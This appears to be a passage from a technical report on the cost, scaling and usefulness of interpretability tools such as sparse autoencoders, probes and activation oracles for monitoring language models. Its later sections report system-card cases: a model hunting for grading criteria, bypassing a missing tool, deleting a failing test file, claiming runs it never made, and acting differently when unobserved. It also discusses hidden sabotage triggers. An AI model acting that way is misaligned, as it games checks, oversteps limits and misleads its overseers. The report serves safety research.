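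Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. On the new data, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the real activation.

These results somewhat overstate how well the probe works on its own, because Smith and colleagues had first used SAE latents to clean their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe trained on the uncleaned data might have learned to detect question marks.

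Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find flaws in datasets. In one dataset, text by ChatGPT usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages where it responded most strongly. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels say the SAE method was considerably easier because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed. They also doubt that the probe would expose a flaw that was only the second or third strongest clue to the label.

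### DeepMind's change of priorities

After these experiments, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The probing results alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported failures in using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour, and the successes with a clear comparison to simpler methods mostly came from narrow settings. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour and turned to other subjects, such as comparing models and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

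The team also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, since a developer who no longer expects an SAE to recover a model's true concepts can accept a somewhat worse one.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments did not test what SAEs are for. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because "harmful intent", as defined in a particular dataset, need not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that in hindsight they are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But they reply that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a tool that fails at it is less useful whatever the reason.

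Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no available data isolates the unwanted part of a model's reasoning. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies, and removed the latents related to gender without any examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but maintains that there are harder cases of this kind that few other methods could handle.

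Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if a team put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. One SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B costs about $1,160, of which $400 is for compute and $760 is for labelling and testing the latents with an open model. The same sum would cover labelling over a million short examples with a strong language model. Money is therefore not the obstacle when someone can describe the unwanted reasoning well enough to label it. Labelling is still an obstacle when labellers cannot distinguish the unwanted reasoning from the intended kind, for instance when they cannot tell whether a model is answering with what it believes or with what it thinks the user believes.

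### Paying once for many directions

Anthropic's defence of the expense is that a developer pays it once. A probe supplies one direction, and the next question needs a new set of examples. An SAE supplies a whole dictionary of directions, and a researcher can often find a relevant one with a few well-chosen prompts. The number of questions at which the SAE becomes cheaper is

questions = cost of the SAE ÷ (cost per probe − cost per question with the SAE)

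The table assumes that finding and checking a latent takes a tenth as many labelled examples as training a probe.

| Purchase | Cost | Questions, labels by a language model | Questions, labels by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE on Gemma 2 9B | $1,160 | 320 | 2 |
| One SAE at each of the 42 layers | $36,000 | 10,000 | 40 |

The amortisation argument is strong if people have to write the labels and weak if a language model can write them. Savings in researchers' time could still justify the SAE. If it saves one hour of work per question, at $100 per hour, it pays for itself after about a dozen questions. A group that downloads a labelled SAE has no upfront cost to recover.

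The SAE compares much worse on cost when a developer moves to the next subject model. Retraining a probe on the old labelled examples costs three cents, so a developer who has to buy a new SAE would have to ask about 40,000 questions to recover its $1,160 cost.

These numbers are a fair comparison only if a latent answers the question as well as a probe would, which was seldom the case in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. But they also leave out an advantage of SAEs, which can reveal concepts that nobody thought to train a probe for. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code, without collecting labelled examples of any of them. Changing the values of these latents changed the model's output accordingly. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the latents' existence, since a model can represent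 deception without deceiving anyone.

An SAE could also miss a feature that nobody thought to look for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. SAEs may recover more features from real activations than from this data. Still, if a safety team searches an SAE's dictionary for signs of deception and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model has no such features.

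### Uses in model development

In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team makes the broadest recent case for SAEs as practical tools. The paper describes a detector for toxic text that has no trained weights of its own. The team looked for latents that fire more often on toxic than on clean examples, then counted a text as toxic if any of a few such latents fired anywhere in it. The detector's F1 score on English text was above 0.90, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Latents chosen using English examples also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

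This detector needs labelled examples, as a probe does. The team used 4,000 per language and found that a tenth of them gave about 99 percent of the performance. They did not train a probe on the same examples, so the result does not show that the SAE was the better choice. The SAE does add an explanation, because each alarm points to a particular latent and token.

A second use is harder to copy with probes. To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the Qwen team searched the dictionary for safety-related latents that the existing training examples never activated. A language model wrote new examples from the descriptions of those latents, and the team kept only the ones that activated the intended latent. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. All the runs in the table also used the same general training data.

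| Safety examples used in training | Accuracy on safety test | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 71.75% | 53.05 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written without the SAE | 72.00% | 48.98 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written with the SAE | 77.75% | 53.23 |
| 120,000 existing | 78.75% | 48.06 |

The SAE thus nearly replaced 112,000 examples. A language model could write that many for about $500, at 300 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, so using an SAE saves no more money than the SAE itself costs. The better reason to use one is that the model kept more of its ability to follow instructions than it did after training on the 120,000 examples, although it scored lower on school mathematics (77.0 against 82.6).

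The team also used latents to discourage models from slipping into the wrong language. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 percent, compared with 0.53 percent under a different penalty that did not use the SAE. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods were nearly equal, lowering the share from 0.96 percent to 0.66 and 0.70 percent. To train models not to repeat themselves endlessly, the team amplified a repetition latent to produce bad examples, which rarely occur in ordinary training. Repetition then fell faster than with the usual training at all three model sizes tested.

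### Tools that answer in words

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input and ask, for example, "What is the secret word?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues released several oracles in 2025, including one for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. This oracle is a copy of that model with a small set of added weights, and training changes only those weights.

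Because the original weights stay fixed, training takes about 4N FLOPs per token instead of 6N. If we assume a million examples of 100 tokens each, training the oracle would take 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and cost about $8. Even ten times that cost would be far less than the $400 for an SAE. The oracle also doesn't require labels for latents, but somebody has to assemble its training questions and answers.

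Oracles take a lot of computation to use. If a question and its answer take 50 tokens, querying one activation takes about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, a thousand times as much as running an SAE's encoder on it. Asking one question about every token of a conversation would take 50 times as much computation as the conversation itself. Oracles are therefore suited to inspecting selected activations, not to continuous monitoring.

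Natural language autoencoders don't need prepared questions and answers. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both learn from the reconstruction error. If both models are the size of Gemma 2 9B and each description has 100 tokens, writing the description takes 2N FLOPs per token and training takes 6N per token for each model. The total is 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs per activation, 2,300 times as much as an SAE needs. Ten million activations would cost about $270, so such a tool fits an SAE's budget only if it learns from far fewer activations. A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the description correctly, since training could give words meanings that only the two models use.

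An activation oracle's fluent answers can be hard to rely on. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) cites a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, as a sign that oracles may struggle outside the kind of data they were trained on. Balasubramanian and Feizi also asked an oracle for the five main concepts in a passage, and 24 to 31 percent of the concepts after the first repeated an earlier one. The oracle also gives no checkable evidence for its answer.

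### Searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi suspected that SAEs and oracles mostly compress their training data, and that looking things up in the data directly might work as well. Their system, HARP, trains nothing. It stores 26 million activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with the text around its token. A language model then investigates a new activation step by step:

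1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads the text that produced them.
2. It guesses a concept that these texts share, such as "music".
3. It averages the matching activations to get a direction for the concept and subtracts that direction from the new activation.
4. It searches again with what is left. If music no longer turns up, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

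HARP covered the main concepts of test passages better than either trained tool. The table gives its results on three other tasks. In the secret-word task, researchers had trained models to hint at a word without saying it, and a guess closely related to the word also counted as correct.

| Task | SAE | Activation oracle | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUC) | 0.704 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
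| Same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.693 | 0.756 | 0.856 |
| Finding a secret word | 51% | 80% | 73% |
| Telling which gender the model assumes the user has | 72% | 91% | 94% |

The oracle did worse on closely related texts, which suggests that it relied partly on surface clues. HARP's lead in detection is weak evidence about retrieval, because the agent did not search its database for that task. It wrote 25 pairs of sentences, each pair differing only in the concept, and took the average difference between their activations. This is a simple probe with labels from a language model, and it beat an SAE latent whose description had defined the concept. The gender result comes from the same technique. Only concept discovery and the secret words test retrieval, and the oracle did better on the secret words.

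The evidence is also narrow. The detection test covered ten concepts, and all the experiments used one family of models. HARP did poorly on summaries of legislation until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to the database. They present this fix as an advantage, since an SAE would need retraining, but an investigator has to know which kind of text is missing to make it.

The HARP paper calls the method substantially cheaper than its rivals but gives no prices. Recording HARP's 26 million activations takes one pass of the model over the text and costs about $1. At 16-bit precision they fill 186 gigabytes, which costs $4 per month in rented storage. The paper says the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on around a billion activations, but SAEs of the width it tested were trained on 8 billion, about 300 times as many as HARP stores. With so few stored activations, rare features may appear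 too seldom for the agent to notice a pattern.

Each investigation also costs more than a look at an SAE's latents, because the agent may take up to 25 steps. If it reads 200,000 tokens at $0.30 per million, investigating one activation costs six cents. After about 19,000 activations, HARP would have cost as much as training and labelling the SAE. An investigator with a few dozen suspicious responses will never reach that number, but a team that wants to explore everything a model does in a day would pass it almost at once. For a known danger, the team could run a probe on all of that traffic very cheaply.

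## Does the cost grow faster than the model?

A probe needs little compute or storage on a model of any size. The requirements for a suite of SAEs depend on how wide the SAEs must be as the subject model grows. Relative to the model, a suite needs less compute and storage if the width grows with the length of the activations, but it may need too much to be practical if the width grows with the amount of knowledge the model contains. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

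### The ratio at a fixed expansion factor

A dense transformer with L layers has N ≈ 12n²L parameters, and its developer trains it on D tokens. The suite has S SAEs per layer. Each SAE has M = cn latents, and training it on T tokens takes 12nMT FLOPs.

training the suite: S × L × 12nMT = 12cn²L × ST

training the model: 6ND = 72n²L × D

suite ÷ model = cST ÷ 6D

The compute needed for interpretability tools, as a fraction of the compute used to train the model, doesn't depend on the model's size. A larger model has longer activations and more layers to cover, but training it takes more compute by the same factor. The only property of the model that affects the fraction is D, the number of tokens it was trained on. Harvesting activations from T tokens adds T ÷ 3D to the fraction, which is small.

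For Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents at three sites per layer, the formula gives a ratio of 1.8 percent, while the model's actual dimensions give 1.3 percent. The formula's estimate is too high mainly because 12n²L underestimates this model's parameter count.

Developers have been training models on more and more text, which lowers the ratio. With c = 32 and three SAEs per layer, each trained on 8 billion tokens, a suite takes 43 percent as much compute as the model if the model trains on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did. The share falls to 1.6 percent at 8 trillion tokens and to 0.4 percent at 33 trillion, the amount DeepSeek used for the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

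Wider SAEs need somewhat more text, so T should eventually rise above 8 billion. But if the number of tokens needed grows as M^0.65, as OpenAI found for GPT-4, activations ten times as long would raise T only 4.5-fold. A dense model with activations that long would have several hundred times as many parameters, and its developer would normally train it on far more text.

### Why a fixed expansion factor may be wrong

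A fixed c assumes that the number of features grows with n. Superposition is a reason to doubt this assumption, because it lets a model store many more features than its activations have entries. Gao and colleagues found early evidence against it when they trained SAEs on increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active latents held constant, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as SAE width increased.

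In DeepSeek's models, knowledge is only loosely tied to activation length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and n = 7,168, as DeepSeek-V3 did, but 1.6 trillion parameters instead of 671 billion. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, its base version scored 55.2, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to V3 with the same parameter count, scored 28.3. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30.1 with n = 4,096. At a fixed expansion factor, the SAEs for V4-Flash would be 43 percent narrower than those for V4-Pro or V3, even though V4-Flash scored slightly higher than V3.2. The test measures only whether a model can produce a fact, not whether that fact has its own feature.

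Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in their SAE with 34 million latents, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. For 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), they compared how often each concept appeared in text with whether the SAEs had a latent for it. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one in M_live, where M_live is the number of latents that ever fire. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

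The team concluded that it had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist in the one layer it studied. Finding all the features in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which the team called untenable without much more efficient algorithms. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) said that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might require "billions or trillions of features".

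In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gave a rough estimate of how many features the SAE had missed. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer. Olah thought that the rarest features might make up the vast majority and might be impossible to find in practice. His estimate is based on what the model can answer and assumes that each place has a separate feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could instead combine broader features, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" to identify New York City.

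### DeepSeek-V3 at three widths

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the dimensions needed for an estimate. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ using a different method. That figure would make the ratios below about an eighth higher. The approximation 12n²L gives 37.6 billion parameters, almost exactly the active parameter count, so the formula for dense models happens to work here too.

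The figures in the table are based on one SAE on the residual stream after each of the 61 layers, dense training on 8 billion tokens, and the H100 price used earlier. At that price, the compute to train the model itself would cost $6.9 million.

| Latents per SAE | Expansion factor | Parameters per SAE | Training the suite (FLOPs) | Suite ÷ model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 18 | 1.9 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 0.17% | $12,000 |
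| 34 million | 4,700 | 481 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 43% | $3.0 million |
| 1 billion | 140,000 | 14 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 13× | $88 million |

Training SAEs as wide as those in public suites takes trivial compute, but at the width of Anthropic's largest SAE from 2024, the compute is a substantial fraction of the model's. With a billion latents per layer, Anthropic's judgement holds by a wide margin. A single SAE of that width would have 21 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, and training it would take the memory of about 2,900 H100s.

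Labelling would cost even more than training. At the open-model price of $0.0058 to label and test each latent, labelling the three suites would cost $46,000, $12 million and $350 million.

Sparse kernels, layer grouping and routing cut training compute 96-fold in the earlier Gemma example. The same factor would reduce the figure in the last row from 13 times the model's compute to 13 percent of it, but nobody has tested these methods together at close to this width.

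A change of architecture can also increase the compute and storage needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro widens its residual stream fourfold, to 28,672 numbers per token, while each block still reads and writes vectors of 7,168 numbers. SAEs on the whole stream would take four times as much compute and storage as SAEs on the blocks' inputs.

### Rare features need more text

The table holds T at 8 billion tokens, which is generous to the widest SAE. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in that much text, and a latent can hardly learn a direction from eight examples. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see each feature some fixed number of times, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of features learned. For a feature that occurs in a fraction p of tokens,

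latents needed: M ≈ 1 ÷ p

tokens needed: T ≈ r ÷ p

training compute: 12nMT ≈ 12nr ÷ p²

where r is the number of sightings needed. Features ten times as rare therefore take a hundred times as much compute to find. The milder growth that Gao and colleagues measured, M^0.65, cannot continue indefinitely.

No one has published a measurement of r, so the next table uses two values for DeepSeek-V3 with a billion latents per layer. The first, 100, is a guess at the minimum. The second, 2,500, is the number of training tokens per latent for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, which had not finished converging.

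| Sightings of a one-in-a-billion feature | Training tokens | Suite ÷ model | Storage at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 billion | 13× | 7.0 PB |
| 100 | 100 billion | 160× | 87 PB |
| 2,500 | 2.5 trillion | 4,000× | 2,200 PB |

Even with the 96-fold saving, the second row would take 1.7 times the compute of the model, and the third 42 times.

### Storage grows more slowly

Recording one residual-stream site per layer takes n × b × T bytes per layer, so total storage grows with nL and does not depend on M. At 16-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3 produces 0.87 megabytes per token across its 61 layers. Recordings of 8 billion tokens fill 7.0 petabytes, which would cost $140,000 per month at $20 per terabyte. Recordings of the same number of tokens from Gemma 2 9B fill 2.4 petabytes. DeepSeek-V3 needs 2.9 times as much storage, although it took 7.5 times as much compute to train and has 73 times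 as many parameters.

For dense models whose depth grows in proportion to n, nL grows as N^(2/3). A model 100 times larger would need about 22 times the storage if T stayed fixed. Storage therefore becomes a problem at this scale only because rare features require so much text. In the last row above, storage would cost $44 million per month. Replaying a smaller buffer would not help much, since the buffer has to contain the rare features.

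### Which way does the ratio go?

The table combines the two assumptions about width with three assumptions about text. It shows the factor by which suite ÷ model would change if a developer scaled up a dense model a hundredfold in parameters, with depth proportional to n, and trained it on a hundred times as much text.

| | T fixed | T grows as M^0.65 | T grows as M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width grows with n | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
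| Width grows with N | 0.2 | 4 | 22 |

If width grows with activation length, the relative cost falls sharply under every assumption about T. If width grows with the number of parameters, a rough stand-in for knowledge, the relative cost still falls when T is fixed but rises under either of the more realistic assumptions about text. In this second case, the relative cost is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because their total parameters grow without a matching increase in training compute. Whether the cost grows faster than the model therefore depends mostly on how many of the model's features a developer wants to find.

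### What researchers have learned since 2024

Researchers have not yet counted the features in any large model, and later work gives reason to doubt that a wide enough SAE would find them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best use of M latents is to assign one to each of the M most common features. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw.

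Some features may instead have several dimensions, like a position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs kept lowering their loss by dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs, with a latent for each. A common feature of this kind could take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. In a simulation with one such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Adding more latents would then be a very poor way to find the missing features.

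Real SAEs may well avoid this, though the researchers leave the question open. When the artificial feature also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. The Gemma Scope SAEs they examined also lacked the large share of nearly identical latents that finely divided circles would produce.

Widening an SAE also seems to improve reconstruction less and less. When extrapolated, Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 with 32 active latents gives an unexplained share of variance of 0.42 at 131,072 latents, 0.29 at 34 million and 0.25 at a billion, not far above the formula's fixed term of about 0.20. Going from 34 million to a billion latents takes at least 30 times as much compute, and the formula was fitted to much narrower SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) calls such unexplained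 variance "dark matter", a term that Olah had used for features too rare to find. The distinction matters because more latents may reveal rare features without removing much of the error.

Developers have meanwhile moved slightly away from a single expansion factor. *Qwen-Scope* uses c = 16 for dense models but adds SAEs with c = 64 for mixtures of experts, to capture finer distinctions. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went up to c = 512 on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that *Qwen-Scope* also covers. Each SAE had about a million latents, and every latent fired at least once in 1.5 billion tokens of fresh text. So a million latents can all be in use even when the model's activations have only 2,048 entries. This is weaker evidence that the model has a million features because, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE can split one feature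 over several latents.

Circuit tracing may not need a trained dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Neurons need no extra training, and their number grows with the model's parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has about 526,000 neurons in DeepSeek-V3 and about 1.2 million in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the result carries over to such models, a developer could trace computations without any of the additional training described in this section. The neurons would still need labels, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to label.

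### Does safety need all the features?

Most of the features that make a complete dictionary require so much compute and storage represent everyday concepts, such as coffee shops. A safety team cares about features that represent deception, dangerous knowledge and hidden goals, and could reasonably ignore the rest.

There is good evidence that modest dictionaries contain useful latents of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found one for openness and honesty in their narrowest SAE, which had a million latents. Amplifying it made Claude 3 Sonnet answer accurately about a word it had supposedly forgotten. Broad latents can also cover rare cases. A latent for security flaws responded both to general discussion of the subject and to flawed code, so a team may not need a separate latent for every kind of flaw. The Qwen team's work on toxic text and refusals used SAEs no wider than 64 times the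 activation length.

A team can also choose text in which the concept is common. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in ten thousand tokens of selected text, collecting 100 examples takes a million tokens instead of 100 billion. Training SAEs with 131,072 latents at four layers of DeepSeek-V3 on a billion selected tokens would cost about $250, including harvesting. How well this works is uncertain, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training data. They therefore could not tell whether a concept gets a latent because it is common in the SAEs' training text or because it is common in Sonnet's.

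A team that can name a concept and collect text about it can usually train a probe instead of an SAE, for less money and often with better results. SAEs may keep an advantage when examples are very scarce. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. They left open whether this advantage of SAEs matters in practice.

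A probe cannot find a danger that nobody has thought of, and a small selection of features is not enough to find one either. Olah's remark that rare features matter less is true of their average effect on predictions. But a feature for a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model sabotage code could be almost absent from the text used to train an SAE and still be the most important one in the model. A rare feature can also fire often if the model is heavily used. In a service that processes a trillion tokens per day, a feature that fires once in a billion tokens fires a thousand times daily.

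A wider SAE can also split a feature that a narrower one represents with a single latent. Anthropic's narrowest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the widest had eleven. A latent labelled "deception" in a narrow SAE might likewise combine fiction, white lies and a model's own dishonesty, and only the last would worry a safety team.

Selected features are therefore a reasonable goal for monitoring known dangers, but finding them cannot show that a model contains no unknown ones. A developer could make the more limited claim that it has searched for features down to a stated frequency. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, the narrowest suite for DeepSeek-V3 would reach concepts that occur about once in 130,000 tokens, using 0.17 percent as much compute as training the model did. Reaching concepts that occur once in 34 million tokens would take at least 43 percent as much. Even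 then, a concept at the stated frequency would have only about an even chance of having its own latent.

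## What fits within the budget and schedule of a frontier developer?

To claim it has searched a model for features down to a stated frequency, a developer needs the compute and staff to run the search and enough time before release to act on the results. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

### Pledges and targets

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team called Superalignment led the effort, and interpretability was one part of its work. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. A later New Yorker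 investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Outsiders could hardly have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise. Quartz reported one person's complaint that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, without naming the team. The pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

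OpenAI also lost people who knew how to do the work. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu among those who had left OpenAI's safety staff. Bills had led the project to label GPT-2's neurons, and Wu co-authored the GPT-4 SAE study by Gao and colleagues. Two other co-authors of that study, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned in May as heads of Superalignment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the company to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). He opens his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* by arguing that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can still steer it, partly through the order in which they build things.

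Neither the pledge nor the target shows how much compute goes to interpretability, and Anthropic's descriptions of its tools don't either. Anthropic gives the approximate layer of the SAE it used on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, but not the SAE's width, the amount of training text or the compute.

### What developers examined before release

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each major model. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one SAE, trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic also used directions for emotions and personality traits, which it found by comparing activations on contrasting texts, and an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe single activations in words.

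Anthropic used the SAE to monitor post-training, the stage in which a base model learns to behave as an assistant. Staff listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and an automated system used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for them. Anthropic then regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's highest value was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

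In one of these transcripts, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria by which its work would be graded. In another, the model lacked a tool for running commands and opened an application finder to get around this. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that it found this way, but it never trained the model on the latents' values. It had chosen many of the concepts in advance and had contrasting texts for them, so probes might have worked as well, but its account of the method doesn't compare the two.

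The verbalizer found signs that the model was aware of a grader, which the SAE missed. Anthropic had told the model to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files, and the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, although the model never wrote about one. The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, and Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Verbalizers can invent details, but Anthropic trusted this reading because it recurred on so many tokens. Anthropic did not test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected what it did.

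Interpretability also helped Anthropic judge its behavioural tests, which are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed directions representing the ideas of being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but stayed below the normal rates of two older Claude models. Anthropic derived the directions from contrasting prompts, so the experiment needed no SAE.

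Anthropic reported a similar finding for Mythos 5, its next model of this class. When the model took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, its activations indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. For the analysis of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a Claude-based investigator read transcripts, using a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the activations differed from what the model wrote. Anthropic mentions no SAE or CLT in this part of the card. Claude grouped the results into ten patterns, and people reviewed them. In one example, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the autoencoder described the passage as made up. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated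 significant misalignment.

The investigator received only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It could explain suspicious behaviour but was unlikely to find a hidden aim that had not yet affected the model's behaviour, which is the case where developers most need to examine the model's internals.

Anthropic treats interpretability as one of several sources of evidence in its formal risk assessments. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists "exploratory" interpretability work among the company's reasons for thinking that a model could not undermine the alignment assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, notes that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 draws on interpretability and simulated scenarios.

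OpenAI has studied a model's awareness of grading through "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). This approach needs no activations, but it cannot detect awareness that the model does not write down. Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini, described earlier, are instead meant to monitor a model in use.

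### Tools for a model that keeps changing

Anthropic trained its Mythos Preview SAE on one snapshot from post-training and ran its analyses on several early versions. It warns that the behaviour it examined may not be fully representative of the final model. For Mythos 5.1, all the activations in the published analysis came from an early snapshot. Post-training keeps changing the weights until shortly before release, so developers can't record the final model's activations until then.

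Developers have little time to run interpretability tools before a release. Anthropic released the first early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Before the internal release, it held a 24-hour alignment review because it worried that the model might damage its systems. Developers who share that worry need results before their staff start using the model, which gives them even less time than if they only needed results by the public release.

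New models also follow one another quickly. Anthropic announced version 5.2 of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten weeks after version 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card again has a section on the model's internals, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A developer can save time by training SAEs on the base model and adapting them during post-training. SAEs usually transfer well between these versions of the model, but they can miss features that post-training creates. Anthropic's study of overly aggressive actions by Mythos Preview suggests that this approach is a partial solution, because many of the behaviours were already present in the base model but some became more common during post-training.

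Checking whether an old SAE still fits takes very little compute. Running 10 million tokens through a model with 400 billion active parameters, with and without the SAE, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and costs $34. A large increase in prediction error would show that the SAE needs more training, but the SAE could still be missing features even if the increase is small.

Probes are easier to keep up to date because a developer can retrain them on the final model within hours, using the old labelled examples. The remaining option is to stop changing the model and delay its release until the tools are ready. How long the delay lasts depends on how much the developer wants to build.

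### Three programmes for one model

The comparison below uses an invented frontier model with 124 layers, activations of 16,384 numbers and 400 billion active parameters. Training it on 42 trillion tokens takes

6 × 400 × 10⁹ × 42 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

which is about 30 times the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and would cost $210 million at the H100 price used earlier. Budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are then worth $210,000, $2.1 million and $21 million.

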